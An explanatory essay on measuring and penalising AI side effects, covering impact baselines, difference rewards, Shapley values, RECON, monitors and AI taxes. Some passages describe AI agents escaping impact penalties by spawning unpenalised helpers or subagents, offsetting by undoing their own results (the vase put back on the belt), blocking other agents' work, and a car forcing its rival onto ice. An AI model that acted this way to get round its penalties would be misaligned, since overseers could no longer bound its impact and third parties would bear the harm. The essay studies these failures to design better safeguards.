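Even an AI system that could observe all of an airline's traffic would need a rule for separating its own effect from everyone else's. The usual baseline, a world where the system does nothing, mismeasures that effect when another system would have done the same job.

Suppose a builder tells two AI systems to pump a pond dry, which does $100 of harm to the neighbours. The systems share the work, but if either stopped, the other would do all of it. Each system calculates that the pond will end up empty whether or not it pumps, so it puts its own impact at zero. Neither is penalized, and the neighbours still lose $100. Writers on AI safety credit Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on low-impact AI, with identifying this replacement problem.

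The problem can arise even if the builder starts with one system. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that if their AI failed to turn on, as their baseline assumes, the operators would probably just try again. If the second attempt succeeded, the baseline would contain almost the same AI doing almost the same things, so the measured impact would be close to zero. They suggest making the AI disregard later attempts, but they leave the details to other work.

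In an earlier blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong worried that the first successful low-impact AI would change society just by being the first, and that this would count against it. As a possible answer, he considered committing to run a million such experiments, so that no single run would matter much. That might well reduce the measured impact of each run, but the million runs together would presumably change society more than one would.

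### Replacement reasoning in AI companies

AI companies face the same choice of baseline when they assess "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline of only older technology, such as that of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. If twenty models in a row each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point, the twentieth model's marginal risk is twenty points when the baseline has only older technology, but one point when it includes the earlier models.

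*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, describes companies whose safety frameworks allow them to weaken a model's safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that anyone who wants to misuse the technology could use the competitor's model instead. Once one company has relaxed its safeguards for this reason, the next company can cite two competitors to justify doing the same.

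The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* calls the marginal approach "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". Both have a point, because the marginal figure estimates what one company's restraint would achieve, while the fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become intolerable. If a company reports only the marginal figure, nobody is responsible for the total.

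### Acting as if the others were off

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy, making each AI indifferent to the others, solves the pond problem. Each system measures its impact as if the other were off. The pond would then stay full unless that system pumped, so each counts $100 of harm. The two penalties add up to $200, twice the real damage, but they lead to the right decision. If a dry pond is worth only $60 to the builder, both systems stop.

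This doesn't require the AI to believe anything false. It can be almost certain that the other system is running, as long as its objective counts only the possibilities in which that system is off.

Armstrong and Levinstein also use this indifference to get a large effect on purpose. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth if it had the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet would be an enormous impact. The designers instead ask one AI, Alice, for the x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate. Alice considers only the possibilities in which Bob is off. In those cases the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses anyway, so supplying the correct x-coordinate changes very little, and Alice supplies it. Bob does the same with y, and the laser hits the asteroid.

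The example is meant to be reassuring, since each AI still has a reason not to do anything else drastic. But it also shows that indifference may not prevent joint harm. Either system can drain the pond alone, so each one finds the harm even when it ignores the other. But neither finds any impact from deflecting the asteroid, because that takes both systems. Two AIs that each supplied a harmless half of something dangerous would also find no impact.

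The arrangement also breaks down if the two AIs can observe each other. Suppose Alice is a robot that comes across Bob at work. Alice's objective covers only possibilities in which Bob is off, so it has to find a complicated explanation for what it observes. Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined, and doubt that it would keep aiming the laser. Ordinary AI agents often see signs of one another, such as slow servers, long queues and edits to shared files, and an assistant that has to assume it is alone would have no sensible explanation for them.

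Alice could try to get around this by learning general ideas of low impact while assuming that Bob is off, then applying them when Bob is on. But many different ideas fit the cases Alice has considered. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if Bob is off and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on. This rule looks contrived, but they found no easy way to rule out every contrived concept while keeping the natural ones.

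They call the indifference remedy a patch for one particular problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it is unsafe, which may be well before it is safe.

Later work on a related kind of indifference shows how much a designer would need to know. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, describes two self-driving cars training for a race on an icy track. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and adjusts its reward so that it loses nothing. This is meant to keep the car from learning to avoid ice, since the real race will be somewhere warm. The adjustment makes each car indifferent to its own braking but not to its rival's. The second car learns to force the first onto the ice, which raises its chance of winning from 40% to 100%.

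Armstrong fixes this by correcting both rewards whenever a controller brakes a car. The first car gets 0.6 for its lost chance of winning, and the second loses the 0.6 it gained. To calculate these corrections, the designer has to know both cars' objectives and predict how well each would do. David Manheim pointed out in a comment that an agent that joined later could break the arrangement. The scheme may be manageable for two cars with one owner, but it looks unworkable for rival companies' assistants, which start and stop all day.

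### A million tasks under each rule

Armstrong and Levinstein didn't apply their patch to crowded resources, but the million-task example gives an idea of how it would perform. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

If a task's damage is measured as though no other tasks were running, it comes to only 0.000001, so all million tasks run and produce the net loss of 200,000. If it is measured given that the others are running, it comes to almost 2, so the task does not go ahead.

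Counting the other tasks works well if tasks arrive one at a time and can measure the current load. The first 400,000 run and the rest don't, which is the best possible result. But if a million tasks check at the same moment and find the resource full, they all withdraw and nobody benefits. They may then all find it empty and return, much as the simulated drivers kept moving their traffic jam from one road to the other.

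The two rules also perform differently under the other damage functions described earlier. The table shows how many tasks end up running if they check one at a time whether to run and can later switch.

| Damage function | Best number | Ignoring the others | Counting the others, from an empty start | Counting the others, with a million already running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
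| Rising | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Levelling off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Measuring a task's effect as if no other AI systems were running works when total damage levels off as tasks are added, as it does for the pond, because a single task then does obvious harm on its own. It fails when damage accelerates or has a threshold, because a single task then does almost no harm on its own.

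Counting the other tasks gives the best result in every row if the resource starts empty. Once a million tasks are running, this method fails in the last two rows, where withdrawing one task prevents little or no damage. This is much like the replacement problem, except that many other tasks take the place of the second pump.

A designer might therefore want to ignore the other tasks in some cases and count them in others. But both cases can occur at once on a single server with a waiting list. Damage may be rising steeply with load, yet counting the other tasks correctly shows that withdrawing one would change nothing, because another would take its place.

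We could instead measure the effect of the whole specification rather than of one task. If all million tasks are copies of one assistant, its developer can compare a world where they all run with a world where none do, and will find the net loss of 200,000. The developer could then tell each copy to run with 40% probability. About 400,000 would run, and the expected net gain would be only 0.24 below the best possible 160,000. The copies wouldn't need to observe one another. But the developer would have to know how many copies there are and how the damage rises, and if the tasks belonged to a hundred developers, each would face the same question about the other ninety-nine developers' tasks.

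### Measuring from the starting state

A designer could avoid guessing what the other systems would have done by comparing the world with how it was when the agent started. But the agent would then also be penalised for changes that other people and systems make, so it would have a reason to prevent them.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to cross the room and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. They scored behaviour from 0 for taking the sushi off the belt to 1 for leaving it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state and close to 1 when it was inaction. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline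 the agent is penalised unless it stops the person from eating.

The same agent in a shared software project would have a reason to undo other agents' work. In the million-task example, the starting state is an empty resource, so each task's penalty is the total damage. This makes a task count the full damage from its own load, but it also rewards a task for blocking others. When 300,000 tasks are running, stopping one prevents about 0.6 of damage, so the score of the task that stopped it improves by about 0.6, even though the blocked task was worth 0.8 to somebody.

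A baseline in which the agent never acted removes the reason to interfere but can create another problem, called offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty treats an intact vase as an impact. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

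Some offsetting is desirable, as when a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries closes it again, an example from Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023). But they warn against undoing changes made long ago, since other people and agents may have made decisions that depend on them. If a coding agent adds a function to a shared program and removes it a month later to reduce its impact, it may break code that others have built on that function.

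Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, while also accounting for delayed effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline rather than the starting state, because a starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause.

This still depends on what "doing nothing" leads to. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Since the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The pond example has the same flaw, with another pump in place of the crash, because any harm that would have happened anyway is not penalized.

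### Helpers that escape the penalty

All these baselines assume that we can tell which actions belong to the agent. That assumption becomes doubtful once an agent can start other agents, as coding agents already do. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, a 2015 post, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computing steps. It could use those steps to create a second AI with the same goal and no such limit.

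A flight assistant could escape a penalty by delegating, without planning to. Suppose its specification penalizes every query it sends to an airline. If it hands the search to ten helpers whose specifications don't penalize queries, its measured load is zero, but the airline still answers just as many queries.

An obvious fix is to count a helper's actions as those of the AI that made it, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong asks whether the definition should cover a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, adds that an imperfect definition gives an AI a reason to build helpers that fall just outside it. Naiff and Goel note that an AI might also persuade a person to do the work.

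How much helpers matter depends on the penalty. Attainable utility preservation limits changes in what the agent itself could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a 2020 post by Armstrong, concludes that helpers can largely defeat this penalty's restriction on gaining power. Relative reachability is harder to defeat this way because it penalises lost options, and an agent can't hide its own losses by creating a stronger helper. As Naiff and Goel point out, a penalty based on the state of the world, such as one using Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of measurements, doesn't depend on who acted, though it still misses small effects.

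One reader of Armstrong's 2020 post compared the problem to parenthood. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the reader doubted that a simple formula could capture this. Another reader replied that responsibility is a distraction when measuring impact, and that simple measures already work in complex environments. That may be right for an agent that is supposed to avoid disasters, but it is less convincing for shared side effects, because a penalty on the airline's total load changes nothing unless it enters some system's objective.

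Helpers also make the indifference patch harder to apply. The patch has each AI calculate its impact as if the other AIs were off, and a helper is another AI. If the patch covers helpers, an agent can start a hundred of them and still calculate that its impact is almost zero. If the patch doesn't cover helpers, the agent needs a reliable way to tell its own helpers from other people's AIs, which requires the definition that Armstrong could not find.

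A monitor can count every system's load toward the combined effect without knowing who started it. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), agents plan their tasks separately, and a monitor then calculates the harm from all their plans together. For example, whether people can get through a narrow warehouse corridor depends on how many robots in it are carrying large shelves.

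## Can a shared harm be divided into the right penalty for each task?

After measuring the total harm from a group of AI systems, a monitor still has to turn that figure into a penalty for each system. Suppose three coding agents slow down a server that other programmers use. The monitor could penalize each agent for a third of the delay, or for the part of the delay that would disappear without that agent. In the million-task example, one of these methods lets twice as many tasks run as the other.

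### Difference rewards

In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA wanted to run groups of satellites and planetary rovers without a central controller. Tumer and Agogino (2002) call such a group a "collective" in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. Each agent pursues its own score, but the designer cares only about the group's result. The designer therefore has to choose scores that lead the agents to a good result for the group.

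One option is to score every agent by the group's result. No agent can then gain by hurting the group, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell whether its own action raised or lowered the score, because everyone else's actions change it too. Tumer, in *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, compares this to stock options, which tend to motivate employees better in small companies than in large ones.

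A difference reward removes much of this noise. It is the group's result minus the result the group would have had if the agent had been absent or had taken some default action:

Difference reward for agent i = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

The agent can't influence the second term, so it can raise its score only by raising the group's result. Much of the other agents' effect appears in both terms and cancels out. Tumer and Agogino relate the method to economists' tolls and to making people count their own externalities.

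Suppose coding agents A, B and C send 1, 2 and 3 jobs to a shared server, and the minutes other programmers lose equal the square of the total number of jobs. With six jobs, they lose 36 minutes in all. Without A there would be five jobs and 25 lost minutes, so A's penalty is 11 minutes. The same calculation gives 20 for B and 27 for C. If A's job is worth less than 11 minutes of other people's time, A's difference reward is negative and A should not send the job.

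The three penalties add up to 58 minutes, although the programmers lost only 36. This happens because two agents slow the server down more together than they would separately, and both agents' penalties include all of this extra delay.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total harm exactly among the agents. Each agent's share is the harm it adds when the agents arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

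| Order of arrival | Minutes A adds | Minutes B adds | Minutes C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The averages add up to 36. In this example they are also proportional to the number of jobs each agent sent, a split that most people would probably call fair.

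Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) compare the two methods in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*. Under difference rewards, the best outcome for the group is always an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. But the penalties may not add up to the total harm. Shapley values always add up to the total and always produce some equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be poor for the group.

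Shapley values can also take far more computation than difference rewards. A difference reward requires calculating the harm twice, with and without the agent. An exact Shapley value may require calculating the harm for every possible subset of agents, and 20 agents have about a million subsets.

Shapley values can also take account of what each agent could have prevented. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Even if both had braked, there was a 0.12 probability that neither would stop, so the paper treats that part of the risk as nobody's responsibility. It divides the remaining 0.88 into 0.64 for the first car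 and 0.24 for the second. The first car gets the larger share because it had more power to prevent the crash.

### Charging a million tasks

The tasks in the million-task example are identical, so their Shapley values are easy to calculate. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the Shapley value is an equal share of the total when the harm depends only on the number of users. With L tasks running, the damage is L²/1,000,000, so each task's share is L/1,000,000. The penalty in a difference reward is the marginal damage, which is almost exactly twice as large.

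| Tasks running | Marginal damage | Equal share of the damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 120,000 |
| 400,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 160,000 |
| 600,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 120,000 |
| 800,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −200,000 |

Suppose users keep starting tasks, one at a time, as long as the charge is below the 0.8 that a task is worth. If the charge is the marginal damage, they stop at 400,000 tasks, which is the best possible number. If the charge is an equal share of the total damage, they continue to 800,000, where the total damage equals the total gain.

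Equal shares fail because they bring back the externality they were supposed to remove. The 400,001st task adds about 0.8 of damage, but its share is only 0.4. The other 0.4 is spread across the 400,000 tasks already running, raising each one's share by 0.000001. No existing user would notice an increase that small, but every new task adds another.

Calculating the Shapley value differently wouldn't help. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to an extension by Robert Aumann and Shapley for groups so large that no single member matters. For a million identical tasks, this extension still gives each task the average share.

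The outcome also depends on whether the penalty is money or only a number in the task's objective. If it is money, charging each of 800,000 tasks an equal share of the damage raises 640,000, exactly enough to compensate everyone harmed. But the tasks are also worth 640,000 in total, so their users keep nothing. With 400,000 tasks, charging each one its marginal damage raises almost 320,000, about twice the total damage. Whoever collects the money could compensate everyone harmed and have about 160,000 left. If the penalty is only a number in the objective, 400,000 tasks still run, but no money is collected, so the people harmed get no compensation.

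The penalty also has to change with the load. When the tasks are identical, a fixed penalty either lets all million run, as at 0.79, or stops them all, as at 0.81.

Equal shares work much better when some tasks are worth more than others. When task values range evenly from 0 to 2, as on the busy day in the earlier example, about 667,000 tasks run under equal shares and the net gain is about 444,000, compared with a best possible gain of 500,000. An operator who can only estimate total damage and divide it by the number of users may still do a lot of good.

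### When removing one task changes nothing

The ranking can reverse in the threshold version of the example, where the damage jumps from zero to 1,000,000 once more than 900,000 tasks run. If a million tasks run, removing any one of them leaves the damage unchanged, so the penalty in every difference reward is zero. If only 900,001 run, removing any one prevents all the damage, so each task has a penalty of 1,000,000 and the penalties add up to about 900 billion.

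The Shapley value avoids both extremes. If a million tasks arrive in random order, the 900,001st triggers the damage, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of being in that position. Each task is therefore charged an equal penalty of 1, a millionth of the damage. Since a task is worth only 0.8, users have a reason to withdraw tasks until 900,000 remain and the damage disappears, which is the best result in this example.

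This works only because the damage is so large. If crossing the threshold caused 700,000 of damage, each task's share would be 0.7 and nobody would withdraw. The net gain would be 100,000 instead of the possible 720,000.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss a similar case. A hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) bases blame partly on how much people believed they could change the outcome. By that measure, each fisherman bears almost no blame, even though the group destroyed the fishery.

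Friedenberg and Halpern therefore work out the group's blame first and then divide it using the Shapley value. The group's blame depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate. Fishermen who couldn't have agreed on a limit because they speak different languages get little blame, while those who could easily have agreed get much more. By this standard, a million users who can't contact one another would bear little blame for overloading a resource, but a developer who could restrain all their assistants at once would bear more.

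Another response is to imagine a larger change than removing one agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes D++, a method for jobs that succeed only when several agents work together. D++ adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. A monitor could do the reverse for an overloaded resource, by imagining 100,000 fewer tasks. That would reveal the harm, but the monitor would still need a rule for dividing it among the tasks.

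### RECON

Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian's *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* uses a division of blame to change what robots do. Their algorithm, RECON, is for robots that do little or no harm alone but cause problems together, like the shelf-carrying robots in the warehouse corridor. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task separately.
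2. A central monitor calculates how much harm the plans would do together.
3. RECON compares this harm with the least harm that each robot could have brought about by changing only relevant things under its control, such as the size of its shelf. It then divides the harm among the robots.
4. The robots plan again, each with its own share as a penalty.

The division in step 3 first gives each robot a number b. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

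b = ½ × (largest possible harm + actual harm − least harm this robot could have achieved)

Each robot's share of the blame is the actual harm times its b, divided by the sum of all the b's. Suppose the actual harm is 6, the largest possible harm is 10, and three robots could have reduced the harm by 4, 2 and 0. Their b's are 7, 6 and 5, so their shares are about 2.3, 2 and 1.7.

The shares add up to the harm, and a robot that could have done more to reduce the harm gets a larger share. But the third robot gets over a quarter of the blame even though it could not have reduced the harm at all. This problem grows with the number of agents. In the million-task example, one task can reduce the harm by only about 2, while the largest possible harm is 1,000,000, so a task that didn't use the resource would get almost the same share as one that did.

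Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings with up to 100 robots: the warehouse, a kitchen where food had to stay away from garbage bins, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral. RECON reduced harm more than the alternatives did in all three settings. Only the half of the robots with the most blame had to change their plans.

Another test used two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The robots met harmful states 40.33% of the time with their original plans, 38.86% with difference rewards and 10.33% with a version of RECON that also learned to predict penalties in new situations.

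This is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence against difference rewards than it looks. The researchers used a modified difference reward which, as printed, compares the actual harm with the most harm a robot could have caused, instead of the harm that would have occurred without that robot. The two robots also received a penalty when either one was in a marked area, so the test didn't isolate harm that arises only when both robots contribute.

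The simulations used a harm function that levels off, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes things worse. With a simple version of the function, the eleventh robot adds about an eighth as much harm as the first. The simulations therefore don't test congestion that gets steeply worse with load.

RECON also puts each robot's own task ahead of preventing harm. A robot will take a less harmful route if it can do its job just as well, but it won't abandon a job that does more harm than it is worth. RECON would therefore not reduce the load in the million-task example, where the only way to do so is to run fewer tasks.

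The robots accept whatever penalty the monitor assigns because they belong to one cooperative team, but rival companies' assistants might not. Computing time is another obstacle. For 100 robots, the calculations took about 4 minutes for the seabed, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. At that rate, a million warehouse robots would need about 86 days, although identical tasks would allow many shortcuts.

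*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, an earlier study by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, suggests that even a crude division can help in a small team. The simulated robots made a loud noise when neighbours pushed boxes at the same time. Dividing the joint penalty equally within each group removed about 50% of the side effects with six robots. Letting neighbours coordinate their actions removed about 60% and interfered less with the robots' own tasks.

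*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) presents RECON as part of a broader method in which robots change their priorities according to the situation. The paper leaves some problems for future work, including robots' limited view of their surroundings, conditions that change over time and interference with one another's tasks, all of which AI agents on the internet also face.

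### Teams of language models

Researchers now use similar methods to train teams of language models, but mostly to divide credit for a shared success. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases credit on Shapley values and reports average improvements of 14% over other multi-agent methods and 24% over single agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time, which takes less computation than going through subsets of agents.

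Rewarding agents individually doesn't always improve training. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe part of a medical image and another combines their work into a report. Training with difference rewards, which credit each agent for its own contribution, gave slightly worse results than giving every agent the same reward, apparently because the individual rewards were noisy.

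These teams have a common goal, whereas the people affected by an unpriced side effect are usually outside the team. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is closer to that situation. In it, language-model agents ask one another for favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising agents for causing such harm reduced the proportion of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

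The researchers also tried automatic feedback that told agents when their earlier changes had caused errors elsewhere. This seemed to help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. However, while a broken test can often be traced to particular lines of code, a slow server can't be traced to particular requests, because every request contributes to the delay.

### What the monitor has to know

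Difference rewards can work even when agents know little about one another. In *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Tumer simulated up to 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to include one imperfect sensor in a combined measurement. The system broadcast the number of sensors in use and their combined error, from which each agent could work out how its own choice had affected the result.

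The results depended heavily on the default action used to score each agent's choice. With 1,000 agents, comparing the choice with the agent's average choice still worked well. Comparing it with the agent being absent did worse than a centralised search, because an agent that left its sensor out always scored zero and learned nothing from that choice.

In the million-task example, the monitor has to publish only one number, the current marginal damage. The AI doing each task can compare that number with the task's value of 0.8 without knowing the load, the damage function or anything about other users. The monitor needs the load and the damage function to calculate the number.

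A monitor that sees only part of the load can do harm. In his work on communication restrictions, Tumer had 100 agents choose among resources that each worked best with five users, and varied how many of the others each agent could see. When agents saw 70% of the group and ignored the rest, they did well at first, but the group's result got worse as they learned because they were getting better at pursuing the wrong score. Agents that scaled up what they saw to estimate the whole group did best at most levels of visibility.

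A developer with a tenth of the million tasks could make the same mistake. If it counted only its own 100,000, it would estimate the marginal damage at 0.2 and let all of them run. Multiplying by ten gives the correct figure of about 2, but the developer must know its share is a tenth to do this.

A model that predicts the total effect well may still estimate individual effects poorly. Moghaddasi tested this with eight simulated firefighting agents, using a program that could replay any moment of a fire with one agent's action removed and the same random events. Agents trained with difference rewards from these replays had an average burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained with a shared reward. Moghaddasi also trained models to estimate each agent's credit without replays. These models predicted the team's overall result well, but their credit estimates for individual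 actions were 9 to 42 times too large, and agents trained with them did no better than agents trained with a shared reward.

The effect of one task is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. If a monitor's estimates of the total damage from the million tasks are typically off by 1%, or 10,000 units of damage, subtracting one estimate from another won't reveal the 2 units that one task adds. The monitor could do better by measuring how damage changes when the load rises or falls by many thousands of tasks, then using that to estimate the effect of one. An airline, for example, can compare thousands of busy and quiet minutes, even though it can't replay a busy morning without one traveller's assistant.

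The monitor also needs an estimate of how severe the harm is. RECON assumes that somebody has already supplied this estimate, through the monitor's design or human feedback. Choudhury and colleagues describe how people could provide it by approving or rejecting combinations of robot actions, after which a program learns to predict their judgements. This is reasonable for a noisy floor or a blocked corridor, because a person can recognise the problem. For split-second delays on a website, the estimate has to come from measurements of the whole service and a judgement about what its users' time is worth.

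## Who could charge for the total or cap it?

After measuring a shared harm, a monitor still needs some way to charge rival companies' assistants for it. The resource's owner, a government, a court, or the users acting as a group might be able to impose that charge. Each would have to measure something different, and the ways to avoid the charge would differ too.

### Bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase thought that Pigou's followers were too quick to propose taxes. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Keeping a rancher's cattle off a farmer's corn spares the farmer but costs the rancher. If the two can bargain for free and the law clearly defines their rights, they will agree on whichever arrangement produces more in total, no matter who holds the right.

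The thousand extra flight searches are worth $5 to a traveller and cost airlines $8. If the airlines may block them, the traveller won't offer the $8 needed to cover the airlines' loss. If the traveller has a right to search, the airlines can offer the traveller $6 to stop. The searches don't happen in either case, and no regulator has to estimate the damage, because each side knows its own costs.

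Coase stressed that real bargaining is rarely free. In the million-task example, cutting the number of tasks from a million to 400,000 would improve the net result by $360,000, or 36 cents per user. If the time each user spends reading and answering an offer is worth more than that, the deal isn't worth making. Users also have a reason to refuse, since anyone who doesn't sign can keep running a task while the others cut back. If the people harmed have to pay others to stop, anyone can threaten to start running a task in order to be paid not to.

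AI agents might make bargaining much easier. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment in a currency made for agents, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its own user. Assistants could similarly trade places in an airline's queue for fractions of a cent.

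This helps only people who have an agent in the negotiation, so a court clerk or a volunteer code reviewer would need one too. Tomašev and colleagues also expect assistants to negotiate increasingly often as users look for better deals, which itself takes computing power and energy. A million assistants negotiating over who should leave a crowded server could add to its load. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better terms for their users, so people with cheap assistants may do most of the waiting.

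### Taxes on tokens, computing and electricity

A tax doesn't require everyone's agreement, but it requires a unit to count. Faivre and Cen compare several candidates for AI. One is the token, the fragment of text that language models process and generate, which companies often use as the unit for charging customers.

| Tax base | Who can measure it | What escapes the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or model calls sold to users | The company that sells them | Most training, and models that companies run for themselves |
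| Purchases of data-centre computing | The data-centre operator | Companies that build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water used in data centres | The utility | Computing that moves to another state or country |

The utility's meter is the most reliable of these, though it doesn't separate AI from other computing. Bornstein and Bedi call the token tax promising because it would penalise wasteful use. But tokens are a poor measure of harm in the flight search. A coding agent can write a short program that sends a million queries, and because the agent generates little text, the tax would be lower than for a student's request for a long essay. An electricity tax has the same weakness, because it covers the assistant's power but not the airline's extra computing.

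A taxed activity can move abroad, and whether that matters depends on the harm. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a data centre emits it, so a tax that drives the data centre across a border may achieve nothing. If the worry is a town's shrinking reservoir, moving to a place with plenty of water is a good result. An airline can charge for searches from any country, so moving abroad doesn't avoid the charge.

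Some governments have started to address data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to it. Ohio regulators require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule is meant to cover the cost of lines and plants built for demand that never arrives. It gives data centres a reason to forecast their demand honestly, but not much reason to save power once their use is below 85% of the contracted capacity.

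A corrective tax set too low can still achieve most of the possible gain. On the busy day in the earlier example, the best charge of 1 raised the net gain from zero to 500,000. Half that charge would raise it to 375,000, three-quarters of the possible gain. A tax can therefore help even if, as critics object, nobody knows the right rate because the harm from one more unit is often uncertain and varies from place to place.

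A rate that is too high stops useful work, and Faivre and Cen take seriously the risk that AI taxes would slow research and productivity. They also warn that well-funded companies may lobby for exemptions while the people harmed are too scattered to lobby back. Those people may not receive the revenue unless the law sets it aside for them.

### When a cap beats a charge

A regulator can cap the number of tasks and let users compete for places, instead of setting a price and letting users decide how many to run. With perfect information, the two approaches have the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which is better when the regulator has to commit before knowing the demand for the resource.

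In this example, a service can't tell in advance whether a day will be busy or quiet. On a busy day, 1.2 million people have a task to run, and the tasks' values are spread evenly from $0 to $2.40. On a quiet day, 800,000 people do, and the values are spread evenly from $0 to $1.60. Busy and quiet days are equally common, and the service must set one charge or one cap for all days. The table gives the average daily net gain from the best charge and from the best cap.

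| Damage at total load L | Best fixed charge | Best fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: $1 per task | $290,000 | $250,000 |
| Rising: L²/1,000,000 dollars | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Threshold: none up to 600,000 tasks, then $1,000,000 | $680,000 | $840,000 |

For damage that rises smoothly, Weitzman's result can be written as a formula:

Advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (v − d) / (2v²)

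Here v is how fast the value of the last task falls as more tasks run, d is how fast the damage from the last task rises, and σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shift in what tasks are worth. Values in the example shift up or down by $0.40, so σ² is 0.16, and v is $2 per million tasks. With proportional damage, d is zero, and the formula gives the charge an advantage of $0.04 million, the $40,000 in the table. With rising damage, d is also $2 per million tasks, so neither the charge nor the cap has an advantage. If d is higher than that, the cap is better.

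A threshold is the extreme case. Keeping a busy day within 600,000 tasks requires a charge of $1.20, but at that price only 200,000 tasks run on a quiet day, even though there is room for 600,000. Lowering the charge to $1.10 would let 650,000 tasks run on a busy day and cause the full $1,000,000 of damage. A cap of 600,000 would prevent the damage on both days without blocking tasks there is room for.

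That is a good argument for capping the use of servers and fisheries that can collapse, if somebody knows the threshold. A cap of 650,000 would be no safer than the charge of $1.10. For carbon, where one more ton from AI does about the same harm as the last, Weitzman's reasoning supports a charge.

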